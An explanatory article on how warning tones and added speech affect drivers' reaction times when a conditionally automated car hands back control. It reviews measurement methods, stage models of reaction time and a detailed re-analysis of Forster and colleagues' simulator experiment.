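# How Sound Alerts Affect Drivers' Reaction Time When an Automated Car Hands Back Control

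## How an automated car hands control back, and what researchers time

Some cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on certain roads and under certain conditions. When such a car reaches the limit of what its automation can handle, it signals the person in the driver's seat to take over, usually with a sound and an icon on a display. That person may be reading or typing. Within seconds they have to look up, work out what is wrong, free their hands and steer or brake. Researchers have timed this response since the early 2010s, mostly in driving simulators. One question they ask is whether the sound makes drivers look up sooner, understand the situation sooner, or both.

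People usually quote a 2017 paper by Forster, Naujoks and colleagues, *Driver compliance to take-over requests with different auditory outputs in conditional automation*. It reported that adding speech to a warning tone shortened the times the researchers linked to information processing (understanding the alert and the traffic, and deciding what to do) but not the time to the first glance at the road. Drivers heard a tone in both conditions, so the study tested the effect of adding speech to a tone and did not compare sound with silence. The short summary "auditory alerts speed only information processing" should therefore be read with care.

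### Automation levels and the takeover request

SAE International, an engineering association, defines the common scale for automated cars in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale has six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Takeover research mostly concerns Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must always watch the road and be ready to step in immediately. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) explains that at Level 3, the driver may look away and do something else while the car monitors the road and alerts the driver to take over when necessary.

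The levels describe the role that the design assigns to the driver, regardless of what the driver does. A Level 2 car remains at Level 2 even if the driver neglects the job of watching the road and reads a magazine. The names of the levels can also mislead. Much of the early research is German and calls Level 3 "highly automated driving", but "high automation" on the SAE scale means Level 4, a difference that Gold (2016) points out in *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance*.

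In a simulator study by Forster and colleagues, a Level 3 car drove at 130 km/h on a motorway while the driver read a magazine. Ahead, yellow lane markings began beside the white ones and gradually diverged from them, so the software could no longer determine reliably which lane to follow. The car beeped and showed a warning, a signal called the takeover request. Whatever the driver does while the car drives, in this case reading, is called the non-driving task. The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the automation can no longer handle the road. Here that point was the start of the yellow markings, and the budget was 20 s, or about 720 m at that speed. If a driver had not reacted, the simulated car would have followed the yellow markings, though the experimenters did not tell the drivers this. SAE International gives stopping in the lane as an example of what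 a Level 3 car might do instead when its driver fails to respond.

The maximum budget depends on how the car detects the limit. According to Gold, a car can announce a motorway exit or a mapped construction site well in advance, because the location is known. It can detect a stranded vehicle, or an object that its software cannot classify, only within range of its own sensors, which Gold puts at roughly 200 m for the best ones. At 120 km/h a car covers that distance in six seconds. Experiments with budgets of 5 or 7 s therefore represent limits that the car detects by itself, while the 20 s budget in the reading scene assumes information from other vehicles or from the roadside.

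A takeover request has to reach a driver who may be looking elsewhere. A driver who is reading can miss an icon, and drivers feel a vibration only if they are touching the part that vibrates, so the steering wheel and pedals are poor places for it. Gold recommends sound because drivers can hear it wherever they look and however they sit. The sound can be a generic beep that calls for attention without giving a reason, or speech that names the problem or the required action.

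### The timed moments and how researchers record them

Researchers measure the time from the takeover request to specific movements of the driver's eyes, hands and feet, because they can't directly observe when the driver understands the situation.

*First-glance time* ends when the driver first looks at the road ahead. Some researchers use a head-worn eye tracker, which records where the eyes point, as Gold, Damböck and colleagues did in *Take over!* (2013). Others film the driver and have a person mark the moment in the video. Forster and colleagues slowed the playback to do this. In *What determines the take-over time?* (2015), Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf labelled eye movements frame by frame at 25 frames a second, so each frame covers 0.04 s.

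Researchers time the first glance in different ways. Gold and colleagues recorded both when the driver's eyes left the non-driving task and when they reached the road, which can differ if the driver glances at a display on the way. They called the earlier time the "gaze reaction", but Forster and colleagues used that name for the first look at the road. Some drivers also have no first-glance time. Zeeb and colleagues had to leave 27 of their 89 drivers out of their first-glance analysis because those drivers had looked at the road before the request.

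*Hands-free time* ends when the driver has put the non-driving task away and both hands are available. Forster and colleagues measured it from video. It makes most sense for tasks with an object the driver has to put down, such as a magazine or a tablet. Drivers in Zeeb and colleagues' experiment had nothing to put away, because they wrote texts and searched the internet on a built-in screen with a rotary knob.

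*Hands-on time* ends when at least one hand touches the steering wheel. Forster and colleagues placed pressure sensors under the wheel's surface. Zeeb and colleagues inferred contact from small, sudden movements of the wheel, a method that could miss a hand resting on it without moving it. In the reading experiment, the average hands-on time was shorter than the average time drivers took to free their hands. This is possible because a driver can touch the wheel with one hand while still holding the magazine in the other.

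*Takeover time* runs from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there is no request, until the driver resumes control by steering, braking or pressing a button. Researchers count steering and braking only above a threshold, because a driver who has just taken hold of the wheel will move it slightly without intending any manoeuvre. Gold and colleagues set the thresholds at 2 degrees of steering-wheel angle and 10% of brake-pedal travel. They reasoned that smaller steering movements only steady the car and lighter braking has no noticeable effect. Gold later estimated that drivers cross the thresholds within a few milliseconds of starting to steer or brake, too little to matter in takeover times of 2 to 4 s.

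*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) still describes these thresholds as the general practice, although *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?* (Wintersberger, Green and Riener, 2017) proposed a different threshold of 5% of brake-pedal travel. The thresholds suit only situations in which the driver has to swerve or brake. When the driver only has to keep the car in its lane, as with the ambiguous markings, there may be no distinct manoeuvre to detect. Forster and colleagues instead timed when drivers deactivated the automation, which they did by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel at once.

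Published takeover times are not always comparable. Liang and colleagues note that researchers agree on the definition in the international standard, from the takeover request to "the start of manual driving", but differ on when manual driving starts. Some count the first sign that the driver is physically back at the controls, such as a hand on the wheel or a press of the button. Others count the first deliberate steering or braking. A driver can reach these two points a second or more apart.

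It can also be unclear when to start timing. Wintersberger and colleagues ask this about combined alerts whose parts start at different times. The starting point matters especially for speech, because a beep lasts a fraction of a second, while the spoken message in the reading experiment lasted 3.5 s. Forster and colleagues timed from the start of the announcement, so their results include the time drivers spent listening before reacting.

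Researchers measure all these times from the request, so a later time includes the earlier ones. If a driver looks up after 0.7 s and touches the wheel after 1.5 s, only 0.8 s pass between the two events. A more noticeable tone that made the driver look up 0.2 s sooner might also bring the hand to the wheel 0.2 s sooner, even if the driver understood the situation no faster. A shorter hands-on time alone therefore doesn't prove faster understanding. If the driver touches the wheel sooner but looks up no sooner, the time must have been saved after the glance.

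Gold describes the takeover as mainly a sequence but adds that some steps overlap. A driver can reach for the wheel while looking up, and begin a manoeuvre while still taking in the traffic. The 0.8 s obtained by subtraction in the example is therefore the time between two visible events, and it may include more than one process.

### Early measurements by Gold and colleagues

The 2013 experiment gave the field some of its first figures for the whole sequence. Thirty-two BMW employees rode in a simulated car at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. They were told that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a request, and they then worked on a standard visual task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. A vehicle in front hid an accident and swerved aside at the moment of the takeover request, which consisted of a tone and an icon in the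 instrument cluster. Half the drivers had a time budget of 5 s and the other half 7 s. Gold and colleagues excluded four drivers because the accident had caught their attention, which left 28.

| Mean time from the takeover request | 5 s budget (15 drivers) | 7 s budget (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First glance at the road | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| At least one hand on the wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| First braking (10% of pedal travel) | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
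| First steering (2 degrees) | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |

Gold and colleagues state the braking and steering times in their text but show the glance and hands-on times only in a chart. The rounded values for the glance and hands-on times come from Zeeb and colleagues, who cite Gold and Bengler's 2014 paper, *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles*. That paper plots the 2013 data again, so the 2013 and 2014 publications count as one experiment and do not confirm each other.

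Drivers given 7 s to take over instead of 5 s looked up only 0.2 s later and touched the wheel 0.3 s later, but they braked about 1 s later and steered almost 1.4 s later. Most of the difference arose after their hands had reached the wheel. Gold interprets this as drivers using the extra time to assess the situation more thoroughly. The driving results support this interpretation and show that a shorter takeover time is not necessarily better. The 5 s group reacted faster but braked more often, and two of its drivers swerved onto the hard shoulder.

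The experiment cannot isolate the tone's effect because every driver of the automated car heard it. Gold and colleagues' comparison group received no warning and reacted in roughly half the time. But these drivers were driving manually and watching the road when the accident came into view, so their faster reactions are not evidence of how leaving out the tone affects drivers.

Other early studies found similar times. Zeeb and colleagues, who also used a sound together with an icon, measured a mean first-glance time of 0.69 s and a mean hands-on time of 1.14 s. Their drivers faced a deliberate emergency, had already been through two easier takeovers, and needed little use of their hands to operate the rotary knob. Any of these could explain why they reached for the wheel faster. Gold also cites an earlier simulator experiment in which drivers needed about 1.1 s to look back at the road and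 more than 2 s to reposition their hands. These are averages from particular simulators and tasks, so they don't establish 0.7 s as a constant of human behaviour.

Researchers commonly use first-glance time to measure attention allocation, which is when drivers turn their eyes and mind from the non-driving task to the alert or the road. Forster and colleagues used hands-free time and hands-on time to measure information processing, arguing that drivers put the magazine down and reach for the wheel once they have concluded that they must drive. Zeeb and colleagues instead used hands-on time to measure motor readiness, meaning that hands and feet are in position to steer and brake. They assumed that these early movements are mostly a reflex set off by the warning sound, which would mean a driver can have both hands on the wheel before understanding why the car beeped.

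## Theories of how the reaction time divides into stages

Whether hands-on time measures understanding or a reflex depends on how the steps of a takeover relate to each other. Psychologists faced the same problem with much simpler reactions long before automated cars existed, and takeover researchers rely on their reasoning.

### Splitting a reaction into steps

In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders compared tasks that differed by a mental step. In the easiest task, people made the same response to every signal. In a harder one, they told two signals apart and chose the matching response. Donders subtracted the shorter average time from the longer one and took the difference as the time people needed to tell the signals apart and choose a response.

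The subtraction works only if the steps run one after another and adding a step leaves the others unchanged. Takeovers easily violate this assumption. In Gold and colleagues' 2013 experiment, manual drivers reacted faster than drivers who had to take over, both because they didn't have to look up and reach for the wheel and because they could work out the traffic more easily. Subtracting one group's time from the other's therefore doesn't isolate the time those extra steps take.

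The American psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed a different method, called additive factors, in 1969. The experimenter keeps every step in the task but independently varies two things that make steps easier or harder, and tests all four combinations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a louder tone saves 0.2 s and lighter traffic saves 1.0 s. If both changes together save 1.2 s, the simplest explanation is that they affect separate steps, such as noticing the alert and understanding the traffic. If together they save clearly more or less than 1.2 s, they probably both affect at least one of the same steps.

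This inference also assumes that the steps happen one after another. To time a particular step, the experimenter needs a change that affects only that step, and changes to a sound rarely do. For example, adding speech to a beep tells drivers why the car is asking them to take over, but it also makes the alert longer and perhaps harder to ignore. The speech could therefore change how soon drivers notice the alert, how soon they understand it, or how willing they are to stop reading.

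### Steps in series

Lorenz and colleagues divided the takeover into three steps. In Forster and colleagues' description, the driver first shifts attention from the non-driving task to what now matters, such as a head-up display or the road. The driver then builds up situation awareness, an understanding of what is around the car and what is about to happen, and decides what to do. Finally, the driver carries out the manoeuvre most likely to succeed. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, give four steps because they separate moving the hands and feet into position from the action that follows.

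If the four steps run strictly one after another, the takeover time is their sum:

takeover time = glance + processing + motor readiness + execution

"Glance" is the time until the driver's first glance, "processing" and "motor readiness" are the times those two steps take, and "execution" is the remaining time until the driver first steers or brakes.

Lorenz and colleagues also discussed the takeover as a switch between tasks. In laboratory experiments, people who switch tasks respond more slowly and make more errors than people who repeat a task. Psychologists suggest that the mind may need time to assemble the rules of the new task, or that the rules of the old task may stay active and interfere. Wiedemann, in a German dissertation on automated driving, likewise treats the takeover as a task switch that slows responses and increases errors.

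Preparation shortens the delay caused by switching tasks, and specific preparation shortens it more than a general warning does. Forster and colleagues expected speech to help for this reason, since a message about unclear lane markings lets the driver prepare for that problem. The comparison with laboratory tasks is limited, because switching between two simple ones usually adds a fraction of a second. A driver who takes several seconds longer than another to put down a magazine is doing more than exchanging one set of rules for another.

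### Understanding and moving at the same time

Zeeb and colleagues proposed a model in which some of the steps overlap. They drew on threaded cognition, a theory in which people can pursue several goals at once as long as the goals do not compete for the same mental, perceptual or motor resources. Working out the traffic mainly occupies the eyes and the mind, so the hands can travel to the wheel meanwhile. The driver can act only when both processes have finished, which gives a different formula:

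takeover time = glance + max(processing, motor readiness) + execution

"Max" means the longer of the two times in brackets. The formula simplifies the model slightly. Zeeb and colleagues say that drivers start moving their hands while their eyes are still turning to the road, so "motor readiness" in the formula means only the time still needed after the glance.

To compare the two formulas with invented numbers, suppose the glance takes 1.0 s, processing 2.0 s, motor readiness 1.5 s and execution 0.5 s. If the stages run in series, the hand reaches the wheel after 4.5 s and the takeover takes 5.0 s. If processing and motor readiness run in parallel, the hand reaches the wheel after 2.5 s and the takeover takes 3.5 s. Now suppose a sound shortens the glance by 0.3 s, processing by 0.8 s, or both.

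| Invented example | First glance | Hands-on, in series | Hands-on, in parallel | Takeover, in series | Takeover, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from the sound | 1.0 s | 4.5 s | 2.5 s | 5.0 s | 3.5 s |
| Attention 0.3 s faster | 0.7 s | 4.2 s | 2.2 s | 4.7 s | 3.2 s |
| Processing 0.8 s faster | 1.0 s | 3.7 s | 2.5 s | 4.2 s | 3.0 s |
| Both faster | 0.7 s | 3.4 s | 2.2 s | 3.9 s | 2.7 s |

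A sound that speeds up only attention makes every later event happen 0.3 s sooner under either formula. A sound that speeds up only processing doesn't change when the driver glances. The driver's hands then reach the wheel 0.8 s sooner if the stages run in series, but no sooner if they run in parallel. In parallel, the takeover comes only 0.5 s sooner, because a driver who has understood after 1.2 s still has to wait 0.3 s for the hands to reach the wheel.

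Forster and colleagues found that when speech accompanied the tone, drivers glanced no sooner but put a hand on the wheel earlier. Steps that happen one after another produce this pattern directly. In the parallel model, faster processing cannot produce it, so the speech must have made drivers start reaching earlier or move faster.

The parallel formula also shows how an experiment could miss a real improvement in how quickly drivers understand the situation. Suppose the driver has to put away a laptop, so motor readiness takes 3.0 s instead of 1.5 s. The takeover then takes 4.5 s whether processing needs 2.0 s or 1.2 s, so a sound that saves half a second for a driver with free hands doesn't help this driver react sooner. The sound and the laptop change different processes, and their effects interact only because those processes overlap in time. Sternberg's rule would wrongly suggest that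 both act on the same step, because their effects are not additive.

The alert may trigger the hand movement directly, in which case a sound that draws the eyes to the road 0.3 s sooner need not bring the hand to the wheel any sooner. In the example, the takeover would still come 0.3 s earlier, because processing starts with the glance and takes longer than the hand movement. A sound that the driver notices sooner would make both the eyes and the hands move earlier.

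### Evidence from an emergency

Zeeb and colleagues tested their model by comparing drivers who differed in how much they had watched the road. They reasoned that if hand movements are mostly a reflex, drivers who had barely looked up should touch the wheel as soon as those who had looked up often. The inattentive drivers should still act later, because they have more to work out.

The 89 drivers followed a black SUV on a simulated two-lane motorway while they worked on the built-in screen. After about 26 minutes of automated driving, the SUV swerved around a broken-down vehicle at the last moment and the car issued a takeover request. A convoy was passing in the left lane, so drivers could avoid a crash only by braking. The car began to brake gently by itself, which left 4.9 to 6.6 s before impact if the driver did nothing.

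Zeeb and colleagues used a clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases, to sort the drivers by where they had looked during the minute before the request. The algorithm compared how often drivers glanced at the task screen and the length of their longest look away from the road. It produced 20 "high-risk", 36 "medium-risk" and 33 "low-risk" drivers. The high-risk drivers looked through the windscreen about once in that minute, and their longest look away averaged 44 s. The low-risk drivers looked up almost 12 times, and their longest look away was under 9 s.

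| Zeeb and colleagues' results | High-risk | Medium-risk | Low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First glance at the road | 0.69 s on average, no significant difference between groups | as left | as left |
| Hand on the wheel | 1.14 s on average, no significant difference between groups | as left | as left |
| Braking (10% of pedal travel) | 2.31 s | 1.86 s | 1.63 s |

The high-risk drivers braked 0.68 s later than the low-risk drivers, although their hands had reached the wheel at about the same time. They also crashed more often, in 45.0% of cases compared with 15.2%. The test across all three groups narrowly missed statistical significance for collisions, so the difference in crashes between the high-risk and low-risk groups is somewhat weaker evidence than the difference in braking times. Only two of the drivers who crashed hit the broken-down vehicle. The others hit traffic in the left lane,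 which the convoy occupied. This suggests that most of the drivers who crashed had not taken in the traffic before they acted.

These results fit the parallel model, in which the time to understand the scene can vary while the time to reach the wheel stays the same. They are weaker evidence about what limits how quickly drivers take over. Drivers had to brake, but the measure of motor readiness was a hand on the wheel, which can happen well before a foot reaches the brake. Zeeb and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers needed about 1.5 s to get a foot on the brake. If drivers needed as long here, the low-risk drivers braked almost as soon as they could, and the time to move the foot may have limited them more than the time to understand the scene.

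The researchers did not assign drivers to groups, so those who looked up often may have been more cautious or quicker in other ways, which could account for some of the difference in braking. The first-glance comparison had to leave out drivers who were already looking at the road, which probably excluded more of those who looked up often than of the others. The experiment supports a view of how the steps are arranged, but it does not measure the sound's effect because every driver heard the same alert.

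The prediction came partly from work on brake reactions in ordinary driving. In *How does a collision warning system shape driver's brake response time?*, Ruscio, Ciceri and Biassoni (2015) studied drivers in real cars and varied what the drivers could expect from a collision warning. The study divided each reaction into perceiving the warning, processing it and moving the foot to press the brake. According to Zeeb and colleagues' summary, expectation changed how long drivers took to perceive and process the warning, but not how long they took to move the foot.

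Reliable warnings sped up drivers' decisions, while misleading ones slowed their visual search for the hazard. When the warning device failed unexpectedly, some drivers did not notice an obstacle in front of them. These drivers were already in control of the car, with their eyes on the road and a foot near the pedals, so the results do not transfer directly to someone who is reading a magazine when an automated car hands back control. But they do suggest that the time a warning saves depends on both the signal and what drivers have learned to expect from it.

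### Reflex or decision

Zeeb and colleagues' reflex explanation is plausible when a driver's hand reaches the wheel in 1.14 s, but much less plausible for the 20 s time budget in Forster and colleagues' experiment, where average hands-on times exceeded 5 s. Those drivers looked up quickly, then took another four seconds or more to touch the wheel. A delay that long fits Forster and colleagues' view that drivers make a judgement before they move their hands to the wheel.

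The time budget does not explain the whole disagreement. In a follow-up experiment, *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), Zeeb and colleagues tested 79 drivers in four non-critical situations. While the car drove, some drivers wrote an email, read a news text or watched a video, and a control group had no task. The tasks did not affect how long drivers took to return their hands to the wheel, and had little or no effect on when they intervened. After taking over, however, drivers who had been reading or watching a video strayed about 8 to 9 cm further from the centre of the lane. The researchers again concluded that the hands move almost by reflex, while distraction impairs understanding.

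Part of the conflict may come from using "understanding" for both the alert and the traffic. A driver can know that the beep means "take the wheel" without knowing whether to brake or steer. Drivers in the 2015 emergency had already heard the same alert twice, so they didn't need to work out its meaning. Forster and colleagues deliberately told their drivers nothing about the displays and sounds beforehand. Those drivers had to work out what the alerts meant, and their hands-on times could easily include the time this took. On this reading, drivers reach for the wheel once they understand the alert, which practice makes almost automatic, and they need not understand the traffic first. Hands-on times that stay the same across non-driving tasks are as consistent with this reading as with a reflex.

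Forster and colleagues also had doubts about matching measures to mental processes. A sudden tone can pull the eyes to the road without any decision by the driver, which is a bottom-up process, whereas looking somewhere because one expects useful information there is top-down. They regard attention allocation as mainly top-down, and write that if the involuntary glance already counts as information processing, first-glance time can no longer separate the two. They also suspected that the glance was a poor measure for detecting a difference between their two alerts, because the same tone triggered it in both.

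### Being able to respond and wanting to

When the time budget is long, a slow reaction isn't always a sign of slow thinking, because drivers may understand that they have to take over and still decide to wait. Praetorius notes in *An Integrative Model of Drivers’ Take-over Time in Semi-Automated Driving* that people prefer to interrupt a task at a natural break, such as the end of a sentence in an email. An early alert gives them time to reach that point, or to start something new.

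Reaction times depend on both how fast a driver can respond (ability) and how fast the driver wants to (motivation). One driver might need 5 s to understand the request and then put down a magazine at once. Another might understand after 2 s but read for 3 s more to finish a paragraph. Both have a hands-free time of a little over 5 s, but a clearer message could help only the first driver understand much sooner. Ability and motivation are easier to tell apart in an emergency, because hardly any driver who understands the danger will choose to delay.

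Praetorius uses a scheme by Janssen and colleagues that treats the takeover as handling an interruption. After the alert, the driver disengages from the non-driving task for the first time, turns to the road, suspends the task and takes physical control. The driver may look at the road, return to the task and look up again, so Praetorius defines suspension as the last time the driver leaves the task before taking over. The interval between the first glance at the road and the moment the driver's hands are free can therefore include several more seconds on the task, and not all of it is information processing.

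Sound could also affect drivers' motivation. A voice asking the driver to take over may make the request feel more pressing, or make it awkward to keep reading, without making the situation easier to understand. It could also reduce the urgency, since a driver who learns from the voice that the problem is still far away may feel free to finish the page. An experiment with a long time budget can show that speech makes drivers free their hands sooner, but researchers need separate evidence of what the drivers had understood, and when, to attribute the gain to faster understanding. They could, for example, stop the simulation at different moments and ask drivers what is happening.

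### Computational models

Some researchers have written computer programs that simulate the steps and produce a time for each. Scharfe and Russwinkel, in *Towards a Cognitive Model of the Takeover in Highly Automated Driving*, used ACT-R, a general framework for simulating thought. It has separate modules for vision, hearing, memory, goals and hand movements, and each operation takes a specified time. Their simulated driver works on a non-driving task while checking for a takeover request. When one appears, the driver looks at the alert, retrieves its meaning from memory and moves its hands to the wheel. It then checks the lane ahead, the left lane and the right lane, and chooses whether to follow the car in front or change lanes.

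In this model, drivers move their hands automatically, without first making a decision, much as in Zeeb and colleagues' account. The two accounts are not fully independent, since Kathrin Zeeb co-supervised the work on this model.

Scharfe and Russwinkel compared the model with people in real traffic near Stuttgart. The participants' car seemed to drive itself, but a co-driver was secretly steering it from the passenger seat. The researchers used videos of 14 participants to build the model and tested it on another 14.

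| Time from the takeover request | Median of 14 drivers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze on the alert | 0.96 s | 0.37 s |
| Non-driving task interrupted | 1.08 s | 0.62 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.32 s | 0.62 s |
| Gaze on the road | 2.28 s | 1.02 s |

The model's times correlated strongly with the drivers' medians (0.95, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern), but this is a weak test because there are only four points and both sets of times increase from the first event to the last. The model was also much too fast. Scharfe and Russwinkel suggest that drivers in real traffic attend to other things before they look at the alert, which would delay every event equally. That could roughly explain the gaps of 0.46 to 0.70 s between model and drivers at the first three events, but not the 1.26 s gap for the look at the road. The match was also poorer when drivers had been reading a newspaper or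 searching for something on the back seat, because the model cannot represent folding a paper or turning the body round.

At the median, the drivers' hands were on the wheel almost a second before they looked at the road, whereas both formulas begin with the look at the road. These drivers looked at the alert first. First-glance time, when it is measured to the first look at the road, can therefore include time spent reading a display. A spoken message might remove the need to read, so that the driver looks at the road sooner because the alert was easier to understand. Researchers usually count an earlier first glance as a gain in attention, but in this case it would partly be a gain in information processing.

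Evidence accumulation models deal with the decision itself. The driver is assumed to gather information bit by bit, as the vehicle ahead grows larger in view for instance, until there is enough to justify a response. Dinparastdjadid (2020), in *Modeling Drivers’ Takeover from Conditional Automation*, describes three quantities that determine the response time. The *threshold* is the amount of evidence the driver requires, and it reflects caution. The *drift rate* is the speed at which evidence builds up, and it reflects the quality of the information. *Non-decision time* covers what happens outside the decision, such as moving the hand or foot. If one ignores random variation, the relation is simple:

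response time = non-decision time + threshold ÷ drift rate

In an invented case, the non-decision time is 1 s, the threshold is 10 units and the drift rate is 5 units per second, so the response takes 3 s. A message that makes the situation clearer might raise the drift rate to 8 units per second, which cuts the response to 2.25 s. A harsh, urgent tone might lower the threshold to 6.25 units without changing the drift rate, so that the driver responds on less evidence, also in 2.25 s.

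Two sounds can produce the same average reaction time, one by giving the driver better information and the other by lowering the threshold, which is the amount of evidence the driver needs before acting. The second response is less safe because evidence is noisy, and a driver with a low threshold will more often reach the wrong decision, such as swerving into an occupied lane. The two-part split into attention and information processing cannot represent this difference, since both sounds would appear to "speed information processing". To tell better information from lower caution, researchers have to look at errors and the spread of response times as well as the average. Even then, the two effects may not be fully separate. Dinparastdjadid cites research in which pressure to respond quickly lowered the threshold and also reduced the quality of the evidence people gathered.

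Dinparastdjadid adapted the model to takeovers by letting the threshold fall steadily after the request, so the driver needs less evidence to act as the deadline approaches. Braking and steering each have their own running total of evidence, and the driver takes whichever action reaches the threshold first. The data came from a driving simulator with time budgets of 3, 6 and 9 s and non-driving tasks that varied in visual demand. These conditions affected fast and slow takeovers differently, so comparing only averages could miss a change among the slowest drivers, who are most at risk.

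The falling threshold can describe motivation, since it can stay high for longer when the deadline is distant, so that the driver waits. It does not describe a driver who has already decided to take over and is just finishing a sentence. Dinparastdjadid also shows that different combinations of the model's quantities can produce similar takeover times and similar choices between braking and steering. Several explanations of a sound's effect could therefore fit the data about equally well, and researchers would need other measurements, such as where the driver looked, to choose among them.

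## Experiments that add speech to a warning tone

For the magazine-reading experiment, Forster and colleagues recruited 10 men and 7 women, aged 29 on average, from a research institute's panel of test drivers. All 17 had already trained in a driving simulator, and each made two drives of about ten minutes. In one drive the car gave only warning tones, and in the other it added speech to the same tones. The researchers randomized the order of the drives.

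Each drive contained one takeover, at the diverging yellow lane markings, and three manoeuvres that the car carried out by itself. The drivers read selected articles in a weekly magazine. The experimenter told them to expect questions about the articles at the end, so they had a reason to keep reading. They had practised switching the automation on and off, but not responding to a takeover request.

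A head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, showed the same warnings in both drives. The warnings changed in three stages over the 20 s time budget.

| Time from the start of the alert | Display in both drives | Sound in both drives | Extra sound in the speech drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 s | Announcement of the problem; colour changes from blue to orange | Two short beeps | "Unclear lane ahead, please take over soon" |
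| 7 to 14 s | Calm request to take over, with a countdown | None | None |
| 14 to 20 s | Urgent request to take over | Three short beeps | None |

A woman had recorded the 3.5 s message in German. The researchers intended it to put the display into words without adding any information.

### Where the time was saved

In the speech drive, one driver never switched off the automation and passed the yellow markings with hands on the wheel. Forster and colleagues left this driver out of their statistical tests.

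| Mean time from the start of the alert (standard deviation) | Tone alone | Tone plus speech | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First glance at the road | 1.29 s (0.28) | 1.42 s (0.42) | No |
| At least one hand on the wheel | 7.84 s (3.16) | 5.66 s (1.96) | Yes |
| Magazine away, both hands free | 9.12 s (5.50) | 6.13 s (2.79) | Yes |
| Automation switched off | 9.86 s (3.84) | 8.26 s (3.01) | No |

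Since all these times start at the same moment, subtracting neighbouring averages shows where the drives differed.

| Interval between average times | Tone alone | Tone plus speech | Change with speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the alert to first glance | 1.29 s | 1.42 s | 0.13 s longer |
| First glance to hand on the wheel | 6.55 s | 4.24 s | 2.31 s shorter |
| Hand on the wheel to automation off | 2.02 s | 2.60 s | 0.58 s longer |

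Speech cut the average time between the glance and the first touch of the wheel by about a third. Drivers then lost some of this gain because they held the wheel for longer before switching off the automation. They still finished the takeover 1.60 s sooner on average, and a car at 130 km/h travels about 58 m in that time.

The hands-free average for the tone-only drive includes one driver who switched off the automation while still holding the magazine and had a hands-free time of 25.3 s. Without that value, the average would be about 8 s, and the advantage of speech would shrink from 3 s to about 2 s. That is close to the difference in hands-on time, which holding the magazine did not distort in the same way.

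Two of the four comparisons were not statistically significant, but only the one for the first glance rules out a large benefit from speech. The 95% ranges given here are rough estimates from the reported standard deviations, and they assume that a driver's times in the two drives were unrelated. For the first glance, the range runs from 0.14 s earlier with speech to 0.40 s later. This excludes a gain of two seconds, so the time drivers saved before first touching the wheel must have come after the glance. For switching off the automation, the range runs from about 1 s later with speech to about 4 s earlier, which is consistent with either a large benefit or none.

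### Why the first glance stayed the same

Forster and colleagues advise against using first-glance time to compare alerts of this kind when the time budget is long, because both alerts began with the same two beeps.

The timing of the message also made a difference in first-glance time unlikely. In the speech drive, drivers looked up after an average of 1.42 s, when they had heard less than half of a 3.5 s message. First-glance time could therefore show only whether the start of a voice attracts attention faster than beeps alone.

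This experiment had no silent drive, so it could not show whether a beep shortens first-glance time compared with a silent icon, even if the difference were a full second.

### The order of the drives

The advantage of speech depended on which alert drivers heard first. Drivers who began with the tone alone were significantly faster in their second drive, with speech, at putting the magazine away, touching the wheel and switching off the automation. Drivers who began with speech took about as long in their second drive, with only the tone, as in their first, so the overall difference between the alerts came from the tone-first group.

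Practice alone cannot explain this, because it should have made drivers who began with speech faster in their second, tone-only drive. Forster and colleagues suggest that the voice taught these drivers what the display meant, and they remembered it in the next drive. Drivers who began with the tone had to work out the display without help, and they were the slowest of all.

Speech and practice may also each save time, with the savings adding up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner needs 10 s with the tone alone and that speech and practice each save 2 s. A driver who starts with the tone alone and then gets speech as well needs 10 s and then 6 s, because the second drive has both savings. A driver who does the drives in the opposite order needs 8 s both times, because the second drive loses the 2 s saved by speech but gains 2 s from practice.

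The two explanations lead to different expectations for everyday use. If speech helps because it explains an unfamiliar display, most of its benefit should disappear once the driver has learned the display, perhaps after a single takeover. If the savings add up, speech should keep helping. Each driver had only two takeovers, so the experiment gives no information about later ones.

The drivers had no advance information, so they also had more to learn from the speech than an owner who had read the manual or seen a dealer's demonstration. The 17 drivers were split between two orders, so each group had only eight or nine people if the split was even. Forster and colleagues call for a replication with a larger sample.

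### What speech changed besides understanding

In the speech drive, drivers both saw and heard the same information. Forster and colleagues acknowledge that this repetition, rather than speech itself, may have helped. They argue that the content of the message probably played a part, because the message had ended before drivers began to put the magazine away. That order holds for the averages, as the mean hands-on time with speech was 5.66 s, about two seconds after the message ended.

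The order of events fits their explanation, but it also fits others. A 3.5 s spoken message interrupts reading for much longer than two beeps. Some drivers may have stopped reading because they could not follow an article and a sentence at once, and after stopping they had less reason to wait. An equally long sound without words would have tested this. Speech without the display would have shown whether drivers needed the information twice.

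Speech may also have given drivers the request earlier, even if the two versions carried the same information in total. In the first stage, the display announced the problem and turned orange, and the explicit request to take over appeared only after 7 s. The spoken request came within the first 3.5 s.

The spread of the tone-only times fits this explanation. They formed two clusters, one early and one near the average, while the times with speech formed only one. The average hands-on time with the tone alone was 7.84 s, less than a second after the takeover request appeared on the display. Some drivers may have treated the announcement as information, returned to the magazine and waited for the request. They would have understood the situation, and speech would have saved time by giving them the instruction sooner.

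Forster and colleagues also counted the drivers who took hold of the wheel in each stage. The largest group in each drive was eight drivers, who did so during the announcement with speech and during the calm request with the tone alone. Three drivers in each drive waited for the urgent request. These counts do not quite fit the hands-on times, because even one first touch after 14 s would have given the speech drive a larger standard deviation than the reported 1.96 s. The counts probably refer to switching off the automation. They are consistent with drivers waiting for the request, but do not prove it.

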